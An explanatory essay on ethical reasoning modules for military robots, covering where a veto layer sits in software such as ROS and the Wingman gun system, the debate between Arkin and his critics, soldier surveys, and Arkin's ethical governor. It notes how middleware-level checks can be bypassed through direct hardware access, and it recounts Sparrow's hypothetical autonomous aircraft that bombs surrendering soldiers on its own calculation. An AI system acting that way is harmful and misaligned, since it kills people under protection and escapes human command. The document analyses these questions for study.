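# Ethical reasoning modules in military robots, and whether they must be built into the operating system

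## What an ethical reasoning module is and where it sits in a military robot

An ethical reasoning module is software that checks a robot's planned actions against stated moral or legal rules before the robot carries them out. In a military robot, most of those rules come from the laws of war, the international law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Typically, the robot's planning software produces a plan to fire at something, the module checks the plan against its rules, and the gun does not fire if the plan fails. The module relies on other programs for its input and does not set the mission or find the target.

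Such modules belong to machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines act rightly through their own processing as well as through the people who use them. The field is small. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) found 48 systems that met its survey criteria. It uses the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An airliner's autopilot is an implicit agent, because its designers built it to land passengers safely but put no ethics into the code. A robot whose gun has a metal stop to keep it from swinging towards its own crew is at most an implicit agent. An explicit agent has moral premises in its program and uses them to decide, as a robot with an ethical reasoning module does.

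### Autonomous weapons and the rules that bind them

The module matters most in an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that whoever activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

Not everyone accepts that definition. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that autonomy is a matter of degree and that people use the same term for anything from a cruise missile to a machine that decides on its own whom to kill. They also argue that negotiators in Geneva have so far agreed on a characterisation, not a definition. The negotiators' governments decided in November 2026 to spend two more years drafting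 an international instrument, and Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they left open whether it will be binding.

The existing laws of war apply to these weapons in the meantime. Distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters from civilians and aim only at fighters and military objects. A robot may fire on a rifleman in a field, but not on the farmer working next to him. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker expects. A mortar crew on the roof of a full apartment block is a lawful target, but destroying the block to kill them may still be unlawful. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as waiting for a bus to pass.

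Military necessity allows only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, and it never excuses what the law forbids outright. It can justify shelling a depot that supplies an enemy brigade, but not burning the deserted village next to it out of revenge.

Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when and how troops may use force in a given mission, and they are often stricter than the law. For example, a patrol may have orders not to shoot at an armed truck unless its crew shoots first, even if the truck is a lawful target. So a module needs at least two sets of rules, a legal set that seldom changes and a mission-specific set that may change overnight.

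To put any of this into a program, someone has to restate it as judgments about actions. Deontic logic, the formal logic of duty, classifies actions as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. For example, calling off an attack is obligatory when the target turns out to be an ambulance, firing on medics is forbidden, and attacking an enemy tank on open ground is permitted, as is leaving it alone.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, build their moral categories from one operator, Ob(p), which means "p is obligatory". An act p is forbidden when refraining from it is obligatory, written Ob(not-p), and optional when it is neither obligatory nor forbidden. "Permitted" covers everything that is not forbidden, including obligatory acts. A module that only blocks forbidden acts does not make a robot perform obligatory ones,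 so a robot could sit still while a wounded prisoner bleeds without triggering a veto.

The simplest system of this kind, standard deontic logic, contains the theorem that if Ob(p) then not Ob(not-p): no act is both obligatory and forbidden. (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gloss the theorem as meaning that the negation of an obligatory act is optional. That looks like a slip, since on their own definitions the negation is forbidden.)

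Real duties do conflict, though. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where both men worked, gives the example of a robot medic ordered to rush medication to a field hospital. On the way, it finds a Marine with a broken thigh bone who may bleed to death without treatment. If a programmer has entered "deliver without delay" and "treat the wounded" as unconditional duties, the logic produces a contradiction and doesn't determine what the robot should do. The programmer has to rank the duties or attach conditions to them, which requires a moral judgment that the logic can't supply.

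### The layers of a robot

A robot's lowest layer is its hardware, such as cameras, rangefinders, motors and a gun mount. Many of these parts contain a small processor that runs firmware, the low-level program stored in the device. The next layer is the operating system, most often some form of Linux, which runs on the robot's main computer. Its core, the kernel, divides processor time and memory among programs and controls which devices each program can access.

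The next layer is the middleware, software that carries messages between the robot's programs. The application modules run on top of it and perceive the surroundings, plan routes and aim the weapon.

The best-known middleware is the Robot Operating System, or ROS, whose name has caused a good deal of confusion. Quigley, Gerkey and colleagues (2009) introduced it in *ROS* as a communications layer above the host computers' operating systems, and explained that it does not schedule processes as a traditional operating system does. The ROS website makes the same point today. Macenski, Foote and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Operating System 2*, describe the second version, which runs on Linux, Windows or macOS. Each driver, perception program or controller runs as one or more "nodes", which exchange messages over named channels called "topics". A node publishes to a topic without specifying a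 recipient, and any other node can subscribe.

This arrangement makes it easy to add a module that monitors firing commands, because an engineer only has to subscribe it to the topic that carries them. Blocking a command is harder, because the gun's driver also subscribes to that topic and receives the command at the same moment as the module. To veto commands, the module has to sit between their source and the driver, and the driver must accept commands only from the module. Macenski and colleagues note that the first version of ROS had no built-in security; the second lets designers set policies on which nodes may communicate and about what.

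American military ground robots use this structure. The Army's common driving software, the Robotic Technology Kernel (RTK), is built on a military edition of ROS. *Annually released, government-owned autonomous software plays key role in student competition* (Aliotta, 2021) lists the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle among the projects that use RTK. Despite its name, RTK is a library of application software, not a kernel. At the seL4 Summit (2026), a conference about a security-focused kernel, the contractor Trusted Science and Technology still described the Army's arrangement as RTK running on ROS, which runs on Linux. Other weapons differ, and a small guided munition may have little more than firmware.

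### One command, from camera to gun

Wingman, a US Army programme that began in 2014, put a machine gun on a robotic Humvee and had a crew in a second vehicle supervise it. *Outcomes from the First Wingman Software-in-the-Loop Integration Event* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2017) describes the software in enough detail to trace a firing command through its layers. The Robotic Technology Kernel (RTK) drives the vehicle, and the Autonomous Remote Engagement System (ARES) runs the gun. Both use the Robot Operating System (ROS) on Ubuntu, a common version of Linux.

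The command begins in the application layer. ARES takes video from the vehicle's cameras, detects possible targets with a deep-learning program, tracks them and computes where to point the gun. RTK supplies the vehicle's position and orientation, which ARES needs to aim, over shared ROS topics. ARES then shows the target to a human gunner and waits for approval. In the U.S. Army's *Wingman program developing armed robotic vehicles to be controlled by soldiers*, Thomas Udvare, the programme's deputy chief, says a soldier will stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future". Wingman is therefore not an autonomous weapon as defined above, but it would become one if the Army removed the approval step, which would require hardly any change to the layers underneath.

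An ethical reasoning module could sit just before or just after the gunner's approval, when the most information is available about what the target seems to be, where it is and what else is in view. ARES already has a modest check at this point. If the gunner approves a target but the criteria for engagement are not met, for example because the system has lost track of the target or the gun would fire towards people who are not hostile, ARES does not fire. If the criteria are met later, the gunner has to approve again. These conditions are far less extensive than a written body of law, but a legal check could work in much the same way.

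Further down, the command reaches the software that operates the gun mount. *US Army Robotic Wingman Simulation* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2018) mentions a fire controller and a driver, whose messages have to match the mount's firmware; when the firmware changed, engineers had to change the driver too. A check placed in the driver would intercept every order that ARES sends to the gun, whichever part of ARES sent it. But by this stage the order consists of turning speeds and a trigger signal, which don't show whether the person in the sights is a rifleman or a medic.

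The kernel then passes the message to the device. A check in the kernel could allow only one program to access the gun mount. This is a strong protection, but the check could not distinguish a lawful shot from an unlawful one. The firmware and the motors come last, and a check there could enforce only crude limits, such as an arc through which the gun never fires.

A check placed lower in the system is harder to bypass but has less information to reason with. An engineer can get some of both advantages by having a high-level module do the legal reasoning and issue an approval, and a simple low-level lock that prevents the weapon from firing without one.

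Two faults from the 2018 simulator tests show why it matters where the module sits. In one, certain buttons on the gunner's joystick sent commands to the driving controls, so the simulated vehicle rolled forward when the gunner meant to work the gun. A check inside the gun software would never have received those commands. In the other, the vehicle's estimated position drifted when it stood still for too long, and the simulated vehicle then swung suddenly to a false heading. A module using that estimate to enforce a no-fire zone around a hospital would have protected the wrong area, even if its rules were good.

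### What "operating-system level" means

People who want ethical rules at the "operating-system level" of a robot do not all mean the same layer, and some use the term for several layers in one text. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine a future robot operating system descended from UNIX, which suggests a kernel and what surrounds it. They also name the mathematical verification of operating-system kernels as a direct inspiration. But in a footnote they liken their imagined system to ROS, which is middleware, and their comparison with the factory-fitted speed limiter in a car suggests a lower layer, firmware. This loose usage has a precedent. According to *Robotic frameworks, architectures and middleware comparison* (2017), the creators of ROS called it a "meta-operating system" because it offers services such as hardware abstraction and low-level device control.

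From here on, "operating-system level" means the kernel and middleware together, the software between a robot's hardware and its application programs. Firmware and hardware lie below this level. The kernel and middleware are named separately where the difference between them affects an argument.

The distinction between the kernel and middleware such as ROS often affects the argument over whether an ethical module must be built into the operating system. Whoever controls the kernel can impose rules on every program above it, including ROS, but rules imposed in the middleware apply only to programs that communicate through it, so a program with direct access to the hardware can bypass them. In *Securing ROS Systems with seL4*, Studer, Pavey and colleagues describe a version of this problem on a robotic vehicle they were securing with Army engineers. They had placed a protective kernel beneath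 the ROS software, but their remaining concerns still included direct access to the CAN bus, the wiring that carries messages between a vehicle's controllers.

### Where the idea came from, and who paid for it

In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello set out a programme for what they called ethically correct robots, initially with hospitals rather than battlefields in mind. Engineers would write an ethical code in formal logic, and a robot would act only if it could prove the action permissible.

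Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the military version with funding from the US Army Research Office. His ethical governor is a separate module that intercepts lethal commands and can veto them. Dennis and Fisher (2018) write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that it is generally credited as the first working system of explicit ethical reasoning in a machine.

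The Office of Naval Research then funded a joint project on morally competent robots at Tufts, Rensselaer and Brown universities, led by Matthias Scheutz of Tufts. Bringsjord worked on the logic. Every decision the robot made would go through a very fast ethical check, and slower, deeper reasoning would start only if that check found a problem. The Navy's programme officer for the grant, Paul Bello, had co-authored the 2006 paper.

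In a 2015 chapter supported by the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argued that ethical controls are dangerously brittle unless engineers build them into the operating system. They acknowledged that their own laboratory had no access to any military robot's operating system.

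## Deciding whether a military robot should have such a module

The best-known case for ethical reasoning modules comes from Ronald Arkin, the roboticist behind the ethical governor. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, doesn't expect any machine to behave perfectly in war, but he does expect machines to behave better than soldiers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

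1. Wars will continue, and armies will use autonomous robots in them.
2. Soldiers often break the laws of war, even after training, and the strain of combat is a large part of the reason.
3. A robot need not act from fear, anger or self-preservation.
4. A robot could eventually have better sensors than a soldier and combine more information before it fires.
5. Engineers can express the laws of war in a form that a robot can apply, and can stop the robot from firing when an attack would break them.
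6. So a robot held to the laws of war could harm fewer civilians than soldiers do, and it is worth trying to build one.

The fifth premise is a research goal. Arkin lists it among the "daunting problems" that remain, along with telling fighters apart from civilians and making clear who is responsible for what the robot does.

The third premise has the most immediate appeal. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits to see whether an approaching car will stop may be killed, but if a robot waits, the army risks only a machine. Even William Fleischman, a computer scientist who wants nobody to build these weapons, accepts in *Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* (2015) that a robot entering a building could hold its fire until someone shot at it, and that it would not take revenge for a dead comrade.

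But a remotely controlled robot can wait too, because its operator is somewhere safe. That part of the benefit comes from removing the soldier from danger and doesn't require autonomy. Arkin replies that distance is itself harmful, because operators on another continent can stop thinking of their targets as people. He adds that abuses have occurred with remotely piloted drones even though a human was in charge.

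He also hopes robots would avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. His example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The example is awkward because software contributed to the mistake. By Fleischman's account, the ships' linked radar systems used the same tag for the airliner and for a fighter jet coming in to land, which made it possible to misread the airliner as diving to attack. A module that received the same data could have made the same error even without stress.

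### The 2006 survey of soldiers and marines

For the second premise, Arkin relies mainly on a survey of American troops in Iraq. The US Army Surgeon General's office sent a team there at the commanding general's request, and the team worked from 28 August to 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines and also held focus groups, according to the Army's news release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). The survey was mainly about mental health, but this was the first time such a team had asked about battlefield ethics. Commanders wanted the answers to improve training.

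About 10% of the troops said they had damaged Iraqi property or hit or kicked a non-combatant when it was not necessary. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels, and the team found similar differences for soldiers who had seen heavy combat and for those with mental-health problems. The table gives some of the other answers, with those on torture taken from the Sun Journal and the rest from Arkin.

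| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would allow torture to get important information | 36% | 39% |
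| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

The survey is good evidence that mistreatment was common, but not of its precise rate. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives the same survey's results for soldiers alone, and some of them differ from Arkin's. In its table, 31% of soldiers would report a comrade for destroying property, compared with 43% in Arkin's account. The table also shows that 13% of soldiers admitted to needless property damage alone, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of about 10% for damage and violence combined.

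The survey also relies on self-reports. Some troops will have kept quiet for fear of punishment, even on an anonymous form, and each respondent decided what counted as "necessary". A bigger problem for Arkin's purposes is that none of the questions about conduct that Warner and colleagues list is about whether the respondent had shot a civilian, by mistake or on purpose. They cover insults, property damage, blows, and bending or ignoring the rules of engagement. A module that vetoes gunfire can't stop someone from kicking a prisoner or smashing a door, and the survey contains little about the killings that the module might prevent.

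The older evidence is even weaker. Arkin cites a study of Vietnam in which all the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities or helped to murder non-combatants. These figures count witnesses and participants together. He also cites a Second World War finding that only 15% of 400 men had fired at the enemy in an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have long disputed that finding. Reluctance to shoot protects civilians as well as enemy soldiers, and a robot has no such reluctance unless someone programs it in.

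Soldiers' conduct is also not a fixed standard for robots to beat. After a second survey in 2007 found similar levels of misconduct, an American general in Iraq ordered a training session of 60 to 90 minutes, in which officers discussed scenes from films such as *Platoon* with their own troops. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers of one brigade surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed about three months after it. Reports of needless property damage fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. The share who would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person rose from 41.6% to 64.4%. Reports of hitting or kicking non-combatants also fell, from 6.1% to 3.3%, but that drop could be due to chance.

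The study had no control group, and the forms were anonymous, so nobody could follow individual soldiers from one survey to the next. Soldiers might also have learned to give the approved answers. But in the 2007 survey, troops who had spent longer in Iraq reported worse behaviour, so time alone would probably have made the results worse. If an hour or so of discussion can produce even half of the reported improvement, Arkin's robot has to outperform well-trained soldiers, which is harder than outperforming the soldiers of 2006.

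### Better than a soldier, or better than the same weapon without a module

Arkin concludes that a robot with a module would harm fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same situation. Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) go further in *The Future of War* and argue for leaving war to autonomous weapons that decide within an ethical code. A weaker claim than Arkin's is that a weapon with a module would harm fewer civilians than the same weapon without one.

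Establishing the strong claim would require measuring how often soldiers and robots wrongly fire on civilians under similar conditions. The 2006 survey doesn't provide that rate even for soldiers. A robot that feels no anger may still mistake a shovel for a rifle, and such errors could easily cancel out the benefit of not feeling anger.

The weak claim needs much less. If a module can only veto shots, then in a given situation it can prevent unlawful shots but can't cause any. It can still do harm by wrongly blocking a shot that would have protected civilians, such as one that stops a gunman in a market.

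This reasoning holds only if the army uses the weapon no more than it otherwise would. Suppose the module prevents a fifth of the unlawful harm the weapon causes per mission. If commanders trust the weapon more because of the module and send it on more than 1.25 times as many missions, total unlawful harm goes up, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Nobody has measured either effect for a real weapon. So the weak claim is quite safe to rely on for an engineer deciding whether to add a module to a robot that the army will use anyway, but much less safe for a government deciding whether to field the robot at all.

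### Who answers for an unlawful killing

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a different objection, which would hold even if the robots performed well on average. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* quotes his example. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signaled their wish to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, but it is hard to say who should be tried when the aircraft does it. The programmers did not choose the target and could not predict everything a learning machine would do. The officer who sent the aircraft had no control over its choice. The aircraft can't suffer, so punishing it seems pointless. If justice requires someone to answer for grave wrongs in war, it is unjust to use a weapon that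 leaves nobody to answer for them.

One possible reply, which the philosopher John Danaher has discussed, is to make commanding officers strictly liable, which means punishing them for a robot's crimes whether or not they were at fault. This would make officers careful about when they used such weapons, but it would also punish some for things they could not have prevented. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Fleischman quotes to attack them, would rather give up the principle that there must always be a human to hold accountable. They argue that if autonomous weapons really did reduce harm, it would be a mistake to reject them only to preserve that principle.

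An essay in The Gradient argues that the robot itself could deserve blame. It describes "machine guilt", a hypothetical internal state that would represent a wrong and its seriousness, and would make the robot revise its future choices when people criticise it. The essay acknowledges that such robots are a long way off. Even if they existed, the families of the dead probably would not accept a software update as justice.

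Sparrow assumed a robot that forms its own reasons, and adding a rule-checking module changes the example considerably. The module would have vetoed the strike unless the robot failed to recognise the surrender or nobody had entered a rule against attacking people who surrender. People would have caused either failure, and a log of the module's inputs and verdicts would help investigators identify them. The module therefore narrows the gap in responsibility but does not close it. Fleischman points to what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands: when a changing team builds a large program over several years, it may be impossible to determine who caused a fault.

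### Human judgment and the dignity of the target

Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), argues that applying the legal principles of distinction and proportionality takes human judgment. He concludes that people and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined, in each case, that it is legitimate. In a passage that Fleischman quotes, Asaro describes the relevant law as a jumble of rules and principles that are open to interpretation. On this view, the rules work mostly by making people think about what they are doing, and a program that returns a verdict would not serve that purpose.

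In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey also calls for a ban on autonomous lethal targeting and challenges Arkin's first premise. He thinks such weapons seem inevitable partly because people misunderstand what robots and artificial intelligence can do. Software has become far more capable since he made that argument in 2012, so objections that depend on technical limits are somewhat weaker now, though Asaro's depends less on those limits.

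The best reply is that the answer depends on why human judgment matters. If it matters because it protects civilians, there would be a stronger case for using a machine that protected them better. The philosopher John Sullins has argued that if a system like Arkin's worked, it would be immoral not to use it. If human judgment matters for its own sake, no test result could count against it, but its defenders must then accept that some civilians may die whom a machine would have saved. Asaro's argument seems to combine the two reasons, and it is hard to tell how much of it would still hold if a machine had an excellent record.

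The appeal to dignity is a version of the second answer. It holds that a machine can't give an enemy the respect that people owe each other, so letting it kill is wrong even if doing so would reduce casualties. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow found the foundations of this idea weaker than critics have sometimes claimed. The strongest form of the argument requires that the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a means by which an officer kills, as a missile is, then whether it shows disrespect depends largely on convention. Sparrow still thinks this is enough to justify a prohibition. Conventions about respect do matter in war, as people's reactions to mutilated corpses show.

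An ethical reasoning module may strengthen this objection. The more a robot's software evaluates whether killing a particular person is lawful, the more natural it is to say that the robot made the decision. It is less natural to say this of a landmine, though landmines are far worse for civilians.

### Whether moral judgment fits into a program

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two further arguments against autonomous weapons in 2015. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules, because it takes a sensitivity to particular cases that no list captures, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes make serious mistakes. The second is that even a machine that never made a mistake would not act for the right reasons, because it can't appreciate reasons at all. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is indifferent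 to the people he kills, and they think there is something wrong with sending such a man to fight.

Spiegel (2024) argues in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that philosophers have no consistent theory of right action to program, a point close to the first argument. For example, a rescue robot that counts lives will go to the larger group, but one that gives each person an equal chance of rescue may not. Attempts to merge the two approaches produce contradictions.

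Arkin replies that a military robot doesn't need a moral theory and only has to apply rules that people have already agreed on, in the laws of war and the rules of engagement. This is a good answer for a rule like "Do not fire on a marked ambulance", which can be programmed quite well, provided the robot can recognise an ambulance. It is a poor answer for proportionality, which requires someone to judge whether expected civilian harm is "excessive", because the treaties give no formula for that.

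The Gradient article also replies that the objection assumes an outdated kind of machine. Modern systems learn from examples instead of following a written list of rules. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo learned to play better than any human without anyone writing down what makes a good move. In the same way, engineers could train a robot on battlefield recordings and simulations that people had scored as morally better or worse. That may well avoid the problem of codification, but it gives up one of a module's original attractions, rules that a lawyer can read before the robot is deployed.

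The argument about right reasons is harder to answer, but it doesn't count against adding a module, because an autonomous weapon without one doesn't act for the right reasons either. A civilian whom the robot spares is also just as safe whatever its reasons were. Fleischman makes a related complaint about Arkin's description of robots as potentially more "humane" than soldiers, since the word normally implies compassion and a robot has none. That criticism of the word is fair, but it isn't a reason to leave out the module, because a robot without one has no compassion either.

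The philosopher Andreas Matthias has raised a more technical question, whether the concept of an ethical governor is philosophically sound. A steam engine's governor measures one quantity, speed, and keeps it within a range the engine's owner wants. An ethical governor has no single quantity to measure, and its owner will sometimes want to carry out an attack that it blocks.

Anne Gerdes and Peter Øhrstrøm argue that a formal system of moral reasoning would need a complete description of the relevant rules and of every relevant aspect of the situation. Nobody on a battlefield has such a description. Fleischman had already concluded in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons* that an ethical controller in software is impossible. Matthias Englert and colleagues add a mathematical argument. They construct an artificial situation in which a robot has two options, one clearly better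 than the other, but the right choice depends on whether a given computer program will ever stop running, which is known as the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so no algorithm can always pick the right option.

These arguments rule out a module that always gives the right answer, but not a useful one. Soldiers also lack a complete description of the battlefield and can't solve the halting problem. A module can also refuse by default any attack that it fails to show is lawful within its time limit, though it will then sometimes block lawful attacks. This default doesn't help when holding fire would lead to innocent deaths. In those cases, the module has to weigh one harm against another or leave the choice to a person.

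### The charge that the module is a smoke-screen

Fleischman's most serious accusation is that research on ethical governors is itself immoral, because it provides an "ethical smoke-screen" that makes the development of killing machines look legitimate. He thinks engineers should refuse to take part. His model is David Parnas, the computer scientist who resigned in 1985 from work on the American "Star Wars" missile defence programme and explained publicly why he thought it could not succeed. Guido Noto La Diega, a law lecturer, similarly asks in the subtitle of *The Artificial Conscience of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2018) whether such a conscience is a marketing ruse.

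The charge and Arkin's first premise can't both be right. If armies are going to use autonomous weapons whatever anyone says, they don't need the cover that an ethical governor provides, and a module can only help. But if public unease could still stop them, reassuring software might lead to their use. Fleischman doesn't give an example of a government that approved a weapon because of a governor, and Arkin's case for inevitability is mostly an observation that the trend is clear. The US Army's funding of Arkin's work doesn't settle the matter either, since the Army could be expected to pay for it whether it wanted lawful weapons or good publicity.

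A related worry is that robots make war more likely, because a leader who risks no troops has less reason to hold back. Writing for the IEET, a technology think-tank, Wendell Wallach argues that a single additional war would cancel out all the lives such robots had saved. Fleischman thinks technological superiority had already made it easier for the United States to invade Iraq. *A case for “killer robots”*, by contrast, argues that autonomous killing machines may even be desirable for the sake of world peace. The worry applies to every weapon that keeps soldiers out of danger, including drones with human pilots, so it is relevant to the module only if the module leads to more such weapons or more use of them.

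Fleischman also cites the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy and Khrushchev stepped back from nuclear war partly because they understood its horror and felt personally responsible. The example strongly supports the view that nobody should automate the decision to go to war, but it is less relevant to whether a robot at a roadblock should have software that can stop it from firing.

### How people judge machines that kill

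Public opinion matters because voters may have to live with these weapons and because the argument about dignity depends partly on convention. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports an online survey that Arkin and Lilia Moshkina ran among soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the general public. They asked about a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control and an autonomous robot. Acceptance fell with each step away from human control, and it fell more between the controlled robot and the autonomous one than between the soldier and the controlled robot. In the survey, 56% of respondents considered it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life.

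Two thirds of respondents also wanted stricter ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier, and 59% thought that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, which is roughly what a module with a veto does. They blamed robots less than any human party, yet 40% held an autonomous robot significantly responsible for its lethal errors. The sample was far from representative. Only 11% of respondents were women, and the typical respondent was an educated man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology and robots. A broader sample might well have been more hostile.

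Surveys of this kind measure opinions in the abstract. In 2015, Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues instead described the same choice to everybody and changed only who made it, in two online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants read about a human or a robot that could sacrifice one person to save several others. They expected the robot to make the sacrifice more strongly than the human, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not making it.

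Malle, Scheutz and Stuti Thapa Magar turned to a military case in 2019. A drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system had to choose between striking a terrorist compound, which would endanger a child, and cancelling the strike, which would risk a terrorist attack. Among participants willing to judge a machine morally (72% for the AI and 51% for the drone), more than 80% thought it should launch the strike, and they held the human pilot to the same standard. But they blamed the pilot and the machines differently, apparently because people readily saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify the decision and were slower to see a machine that way.

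This is slightly uncomfortable for a module's designer, because a module that can only veto produces inaction, and the 2015 results suggest that people may blame a robot for inaction more than they would blame a person. But the participants read short written stories at home, and people could react quite differently to a real strike.

People blame robots face to face, at least over small things. The Gradient's essay describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie, secretly controlled by the researchers, wrongly told players that they had lost a game. Many argued with it, and 65% held it accountable to some degree. Nobody held a vending machine accountable, while most held a human fully accountable. The result is evidence against the assumption that people will treat a robot's decisions as mere malfunctions, although a dispute over a game is very different from a killing.

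### A ban, or a human in control

Critics of autonomous weapons mostly propose to prohibit them or to require human control, and the two often amount to the same rule. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* suggests building a treaty around the sentence "machines shall not decide to kill". A state that accepted this rule could still use armed robots, but a person would have to make each decision to use lethal force. Governments are still negotiating whether to adopt a rule of this kind.

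A ban that states obeyed would deal with Sparrow's and Asaro's objections more completely than any software could. It would also make the strong claim irrelevant, since no robot would be making a soldier's decisions. The difficulty is states that don't sign, or that sign and cheat. A weapon that waits for a human to press a button may differ from one that doesn't by only a few lines of code, which an inspector would struggle to check.

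Human control can also be weak in practice, as Fleischman, who opposes autonomy, explains. Armies save money when one operator supervises many robots, but people are bad at supervising many things at once. An enemy can jam the link between operator and robot, which creates pressure to let the robot act alone when the link fails. People also tend to believe what a computer tells them, so an operator who approves forty targets an hour on a screen may be exercising very little judgment.

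A military robot can have both a module and a human who approves its targets. On a vehicle like Wingman, where a gunner approves each target, a module might catch a tired gunner's mistake, and the gunner might notice a surrender that the module's sensors had missed. The case for using a module this way doesn't depend on the strong claim, and most of the objections to autonomous killing don't apply to it. The main remaining danger is that the gunner will start to rely on the module and stop checking the targets.

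## Writing the laws of war as rules: Arkin's ethical governor

Before a module can check an attack against the law, someone has to write the law in a form that a program can evaluate. Arkin's laboratory did this on a small scale in 2009, when it built a prototype of the ethical governor and tested it on a simulated drone. The team programmed the drone's controller to attack every enemy it identified, so the governor always had an attack to check.

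Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the governor as largely a "bolt-on component" between the robot's controller and its actuators, the devices that carry out the controller's commands. Formally, the governor must ensure that the robot never carries out an action from the set of unethical lethal responses. When the controller proposes such an action, the governor replaces it with the "null response", which means not attacking, or with an attack that the rules permit.

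### From a legal text to a constraint

Each rule in the governor is a record called a constraint. The table shows the fields of a constraint and how the team filled them in for a rule that protects cultural property.

| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
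| Brief description | A label for the operator | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The legal text | Bans attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Classification | The legal principle, used to sort the rules | (Left out of the team's example) |
| Logical form | The condition that triggers the rule | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

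Only the type, the active flag and the logical form affect the verdict. The classification affects the order in which the program checks the rules, and the remaining fields are for people to read. A lawyer who approves the full description is therefore approving text that the program never evaluates.

In this example, the text forbids attacks on cultural property, but the formula forbids attacks on anything near it. The formula therefore rules out attacking a tank parked beside a museum, even with a weapon that would leave the museum untouched. Someone also has to decide how many metres count as "near".

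The formula also leaves out the law's exceptions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the American military's instruction on protected sites and civilian harm, explains that a school loses its protection if the enemy stores weapons in it. A hospital can lose its protection only after the enemy has ignored a warning, which must set a reasonable time limit where appropriate. A programmer could add a condition such as "and the enemy is not using the site for military purposes", but the robot would then need evidence about how people are using a building, which is much harder to get than the building's location.

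The prototype's formulas use propositional logic, in which statements are true or false and words like "and" and "not" connect them. Only the "type" field records that something is forbidden. Arkin and colleagues think a robot on the battlefield doesn't need deontic logic, because the laws of war and the rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they require and forbid. They would use deontic logic for deeper reasoning in areas such as healthcare.

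The governor keeps its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, and changing it requires "two-key" permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. In this design, the laws of war supply only prohibitions, and every obligation to attack comes from a commander through the rules of engagement.

### Turning the battlefield into statements

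A part of the governor called the evidence generator works out facts that a camera doesn't provide directly, such as whether a target is near a cultural landmark. It uses the sensor data, the proposed attack, the mission's boundaries and any intelligence that arrives over military networks. It writes the results as logical assertions on a shared "blackboard" and recomputes them whenever the controller proposes another action.

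The robot's perception system gives each possible target a class, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty. The design assumes that the system can do this accurately. If the certainty reaches a threshold set before the mission, the governor treats the target as "discriminated", meaning identified well enough to attack. The rules then treat a target that barely reached the threshold the same as one that the robot identified almost beyond doubt.

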